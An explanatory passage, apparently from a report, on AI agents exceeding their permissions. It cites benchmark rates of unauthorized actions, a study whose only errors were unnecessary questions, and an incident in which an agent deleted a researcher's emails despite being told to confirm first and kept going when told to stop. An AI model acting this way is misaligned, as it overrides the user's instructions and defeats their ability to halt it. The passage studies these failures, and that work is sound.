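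The benchmarks mostly count violations without separating these causes. One way to separate them is to state the boundary explicitly and see whether the errors stop. Pochampally did this with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, though on a different set of cases. The models scored between 97.3% and 100%, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. In 17 more cases with working tools, they never attempted an unauthorized action. This suggests that misjudgments and missing boundaries explain much of the error in ambiguous cases, although the tests were short and the models had little reason to break a rule.

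Agents don't always follow the rules they are given. Yan describes an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting" on her email. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The agent may have knowingly violated the instruction, but an agent that has lost track of an instruction can behave the same way.

When an agent can't infer what is permitted from the information it has, it needs to ask the user. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their permissions in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software, the amount of reasoning and the subject of the task. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may ask more often on tasks where the boundary is easier to notice. The simulated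 user in these tests also refused every unauthorized action an agent proposed, whereas 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.
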